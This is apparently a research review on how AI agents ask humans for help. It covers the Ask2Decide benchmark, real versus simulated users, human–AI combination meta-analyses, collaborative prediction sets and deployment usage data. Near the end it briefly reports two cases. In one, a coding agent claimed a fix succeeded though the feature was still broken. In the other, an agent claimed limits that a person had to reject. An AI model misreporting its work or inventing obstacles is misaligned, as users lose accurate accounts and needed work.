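A fact can change the result without changing which plan is best. In the candy task, the best achievable profit is $2,800. An agent with an outdated price for glucose syrup would expect $3,250, but the best blend is the same at both prices, so the regret is zero. The price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093. Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two shared-ride vehicles, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference on its own, but has a regret of 0.141 when the agent knows all the other facts.

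Tang and colleagues also planted facts that resemble the relevant ones but don't change the best plan. In the shared-ride task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not. An agent that asks about everything will uncover both kinds of fact equally often, while one that thinks about its plan should uncover more of the relevant ones.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts | Relevant facts uncovered | Look-alikes uncovered |
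|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts, their plans were infeasible on only 5% to 28% of tasks. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than irrelevant look-alikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes. The agents had a solver, so they could have tested a question before asking it by replanning with each possible answer. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way but have not tried it.

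They attribute most of the loss to the agents' failure to ask about what matters. The results on the easy and medium tasks support this, because every model's loss was close to zero when it had all the facts. But on the 17 larger tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with all the facts, so it also had trouble modelling and solving the problem.

The agents could also learn from rejected plans. After up to two revisions, the models' losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it had asked almost no questions. Scoring only final plans would reward this trial and error as if it were good questioning, so the benchmark's main score uses the first plan.

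### Real and simulated users

The operator in these tests was a simulation called CalOp, which Tang and colleagues modelled on real people. Nineteen participants had played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. Often they said only that the plan was wrong. CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of such replies, compared with 7% for a default simulated operator, a language model with the same facts and a single prompt.

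| Operator | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Default simulation | 48.5% | 6.1% |

The default simulation understated how well the agent asked people for help, and perhaps slightly overstated how well it recovered. The participants were not experts in the tasks, and the software could show them whether each plan would work. A real dispatcher has to notice a bad plan unaided, so the corrections agents get in practice may be even less useful.

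These differences weaken conclusions about agents that have faced only simulated users, such as REVOIR and the agent of Dong and colleagues. The results for REVOIR with corrections allowed are weakened most, because they depend on users who explain what went wrong. A comparison between two methods may still hold if both faced the same simulated user, but not if one relies more on corrections. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks (2026)* compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones and found that the simulations inflated agents' success rates. The simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

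Simulated users can also make asking questions look harmful. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, and 78% of those users' answers added details that were not in the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking. The agents also often asked poor questions. Of 609 questions, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 24% about one the user had left out.

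Ask2Decide's main finding held when CalOp replaced the default operator. On 24 of the smaller tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was infeasible 14 times with the default operator and 16 times with CalOp, but only once or twice when the operator supplied every fact at the start. Having to ask for facts therefore affected feasibility much more than the choice of simulated operator did, at least for this one model in a single run of each task.

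### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Ask2Decide does not test how well the operators would have planned alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathers 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

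Picking the better of two measured scores makes this baseline slightly too high (the optimizer's curse). If both scores had a standard error of 0.1, this bias would account for at most about 0.06 of the shortfall.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 (not significantly different from 0) |
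| Person better than AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one study show the pattern. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and people with the AI's advice were 90% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. By Good's theorem, people who knew how reliable the AI was and weighed its advice correctly could expect to do at least as well as the AI, since they could always follow it. When people with advice do worse than the AI, as they did with the reviews, this suggests that they gave the advice the wrong weight.

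They may have had no way to learn the right one. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case. Combinations scored 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its advice, they scored 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

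The 2024 result also came mostly from older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that it was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis, found a shortfall again. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from just 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also did almost all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step.

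In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, although this finding is exploratory. The delivery robot and its dispatcher work this way, since the dispatcher reports on the bridge and the robot plans. In over 95% of cases in the 2024 analysis, a person instead made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The losses in that analysis are therefore stronger evidence against letting a dispatcher overrule the robot than against having the robot weigh the dispatcher's report by Bayes' rule.

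### Combining judgements by a rule

Berger and colleagues note that combinations reliably beat both sides when a formula merges independent judgements from people and AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found this for diagnoses by physicians and language models. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, developed a rule for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one. A person proposes a list, and the AI removes some answers and adds others. Noorani and colleagues set two requirements:

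- If the right answer is on the person's list, the AI removes it with probability below ε.
- If the right answer is missing from the person's list, the AI adds it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The shortest lists meeting both requirements provably come from two cut-offs. The AI keeps an answer the person proposed if its probability is above one cut-off, and adds an answer the person omitted if its probability is above the other. As in KnowNo, the designer sets the cut-offs from past cases and gets the same kind of guarantee. Another version adjusts the cut-offs after every case, because people may change what they propose once they have worked with the AI.

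If the person's list is always empty, or always contains every answer, it adds no information and the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction by the AI alone. The list improves the AI's sets to the extent that, given the AI's own information, answers on the list are more likely to be right than answers off it. Noorani and colleagues tested this on noisy photographs from 16 categories. As the person's proposal, they used the category that several annotators had chosen most often.

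| Image noise | Person right | Coverage of combined list | Average length, combined | Average length, AI alone at similar coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 92.6% | 97.6% | 1.43 | 2.27 |
| Higher | 72.5% | 88.2% | 1.36 | 1.48 |

Coverage is the share of lists that include the right answer. On the noisier images, where people were right 72.5% of the time, the combination was set to keep 95% of the person's right answers and recover 70% of those the person missed, for a coverage of 0.725 × 0.95 + 0.275 × 0.70 = 0.88. The person's input shortened the AI's lists by 37% on the clearer images but by only 8% on the noisier ones, where people were less accurate.

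A weaker AI benefited more from help. In a test on medical diagnosis with a single proposed diagnosis, GPT-4o's average list shrank from 4.64 to 2.84 diagnoses with slightly better coverage, while GPT-5's shrank from 1.76 to 1.59 at the same coverage. But the "human" proposals in that test came from a rule-based program, and those in a third test were true values with random noise added. Only the photograph test used real people's answers, and it used a group's most common answer instead of one person's. Shorter lists also don't guarantee better decisions, since a shorter list helps the delivery robot only if the robot then picks a better route.

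### What an interruption seems to be worth

People may refuse to help even when helping would benefit them. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*, studied this with 26 people and 768 short games. A person and a computer each chased a moving goal on a board and shared their combined score. The computer could not see its own goal after the start, but once per game it could ask the person where the goal was. If the person agreed, both lost a turn. To maximize the combined score, the person should have agreed whenever the computer's expected gain was greater than the two players' combined loss from missing a turn.

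The table gives the share of requests that people accepted when they believed their partner was a computer.

| True effect on combined score | Early in the game | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16% | 16% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 70% | 81% |
| 3.5 | 91% | 97% | 79% |
| 6.0 | 91% | 95% | 95% |

People judged large gains well and small ones poorly. They refused most of the slightly useful interruptions early in the game and accepted many slightly harmful ones late. A lost turn hurt their own score less as the game went on, and the effect on their own score predicted their answers better than the effect on the computer's score did. In games where Kamar and colleagues told people that the computer was a human partner, acceptance of early requests with a small gain rose from 27% to 72%.

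The delivery robot's question after a "closed" report has a net value of only 2.7, so a dispatcher might misjudge how useful it is. A test should therefore record refusals as well as answers, and compare how useful each question seemed to the person with how useful it was. A designer who relied only on dispatchers' opinions might remove questions that help and keep some that don't.

### What usage data can show

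Developers can also count how often deployed agents ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent that writes software, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

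New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and new users start with settings that require approval.

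These figures can't show whether the questions improved anything. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude classified the reasons for each stop, and the data come from one company's product, used mostly for programming. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but better models could explain both changes. Interruption counts also leave out problems that users discover after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, includes a case where the agent reported a successful fix but the user found the feature still broken.

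The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of their quality. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined a project in which a person and a coding agent worked to speed up low-level code. Of the agent's 35 questions, 24 offered the person the choice to stop or accept the current state. Every large improvement followed a question from the person that moved the agent to another part of the system or rejected a limit it had claimed. None followed a message containing information the agent lacked, since the agent could already have made the necessary measurements itself. In this one project, the person helped by giving the agent a reason to investigate, which is an exception to the premise that a helper must know something the agent doesn't.

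A developer could test whether an agent's questions improve its decisions by withholding some of them at random and comparing the results. This may take a long time when the gain is small. After a "closed" report, asking the dispatcher raises the delivery robot's utility by 2.7 on average, but individual trip results have a standard deviation of about 40. The robot would need to ask about 870 questions, over some 3,300 trips, for the expected gain to be two standard errors above zero.
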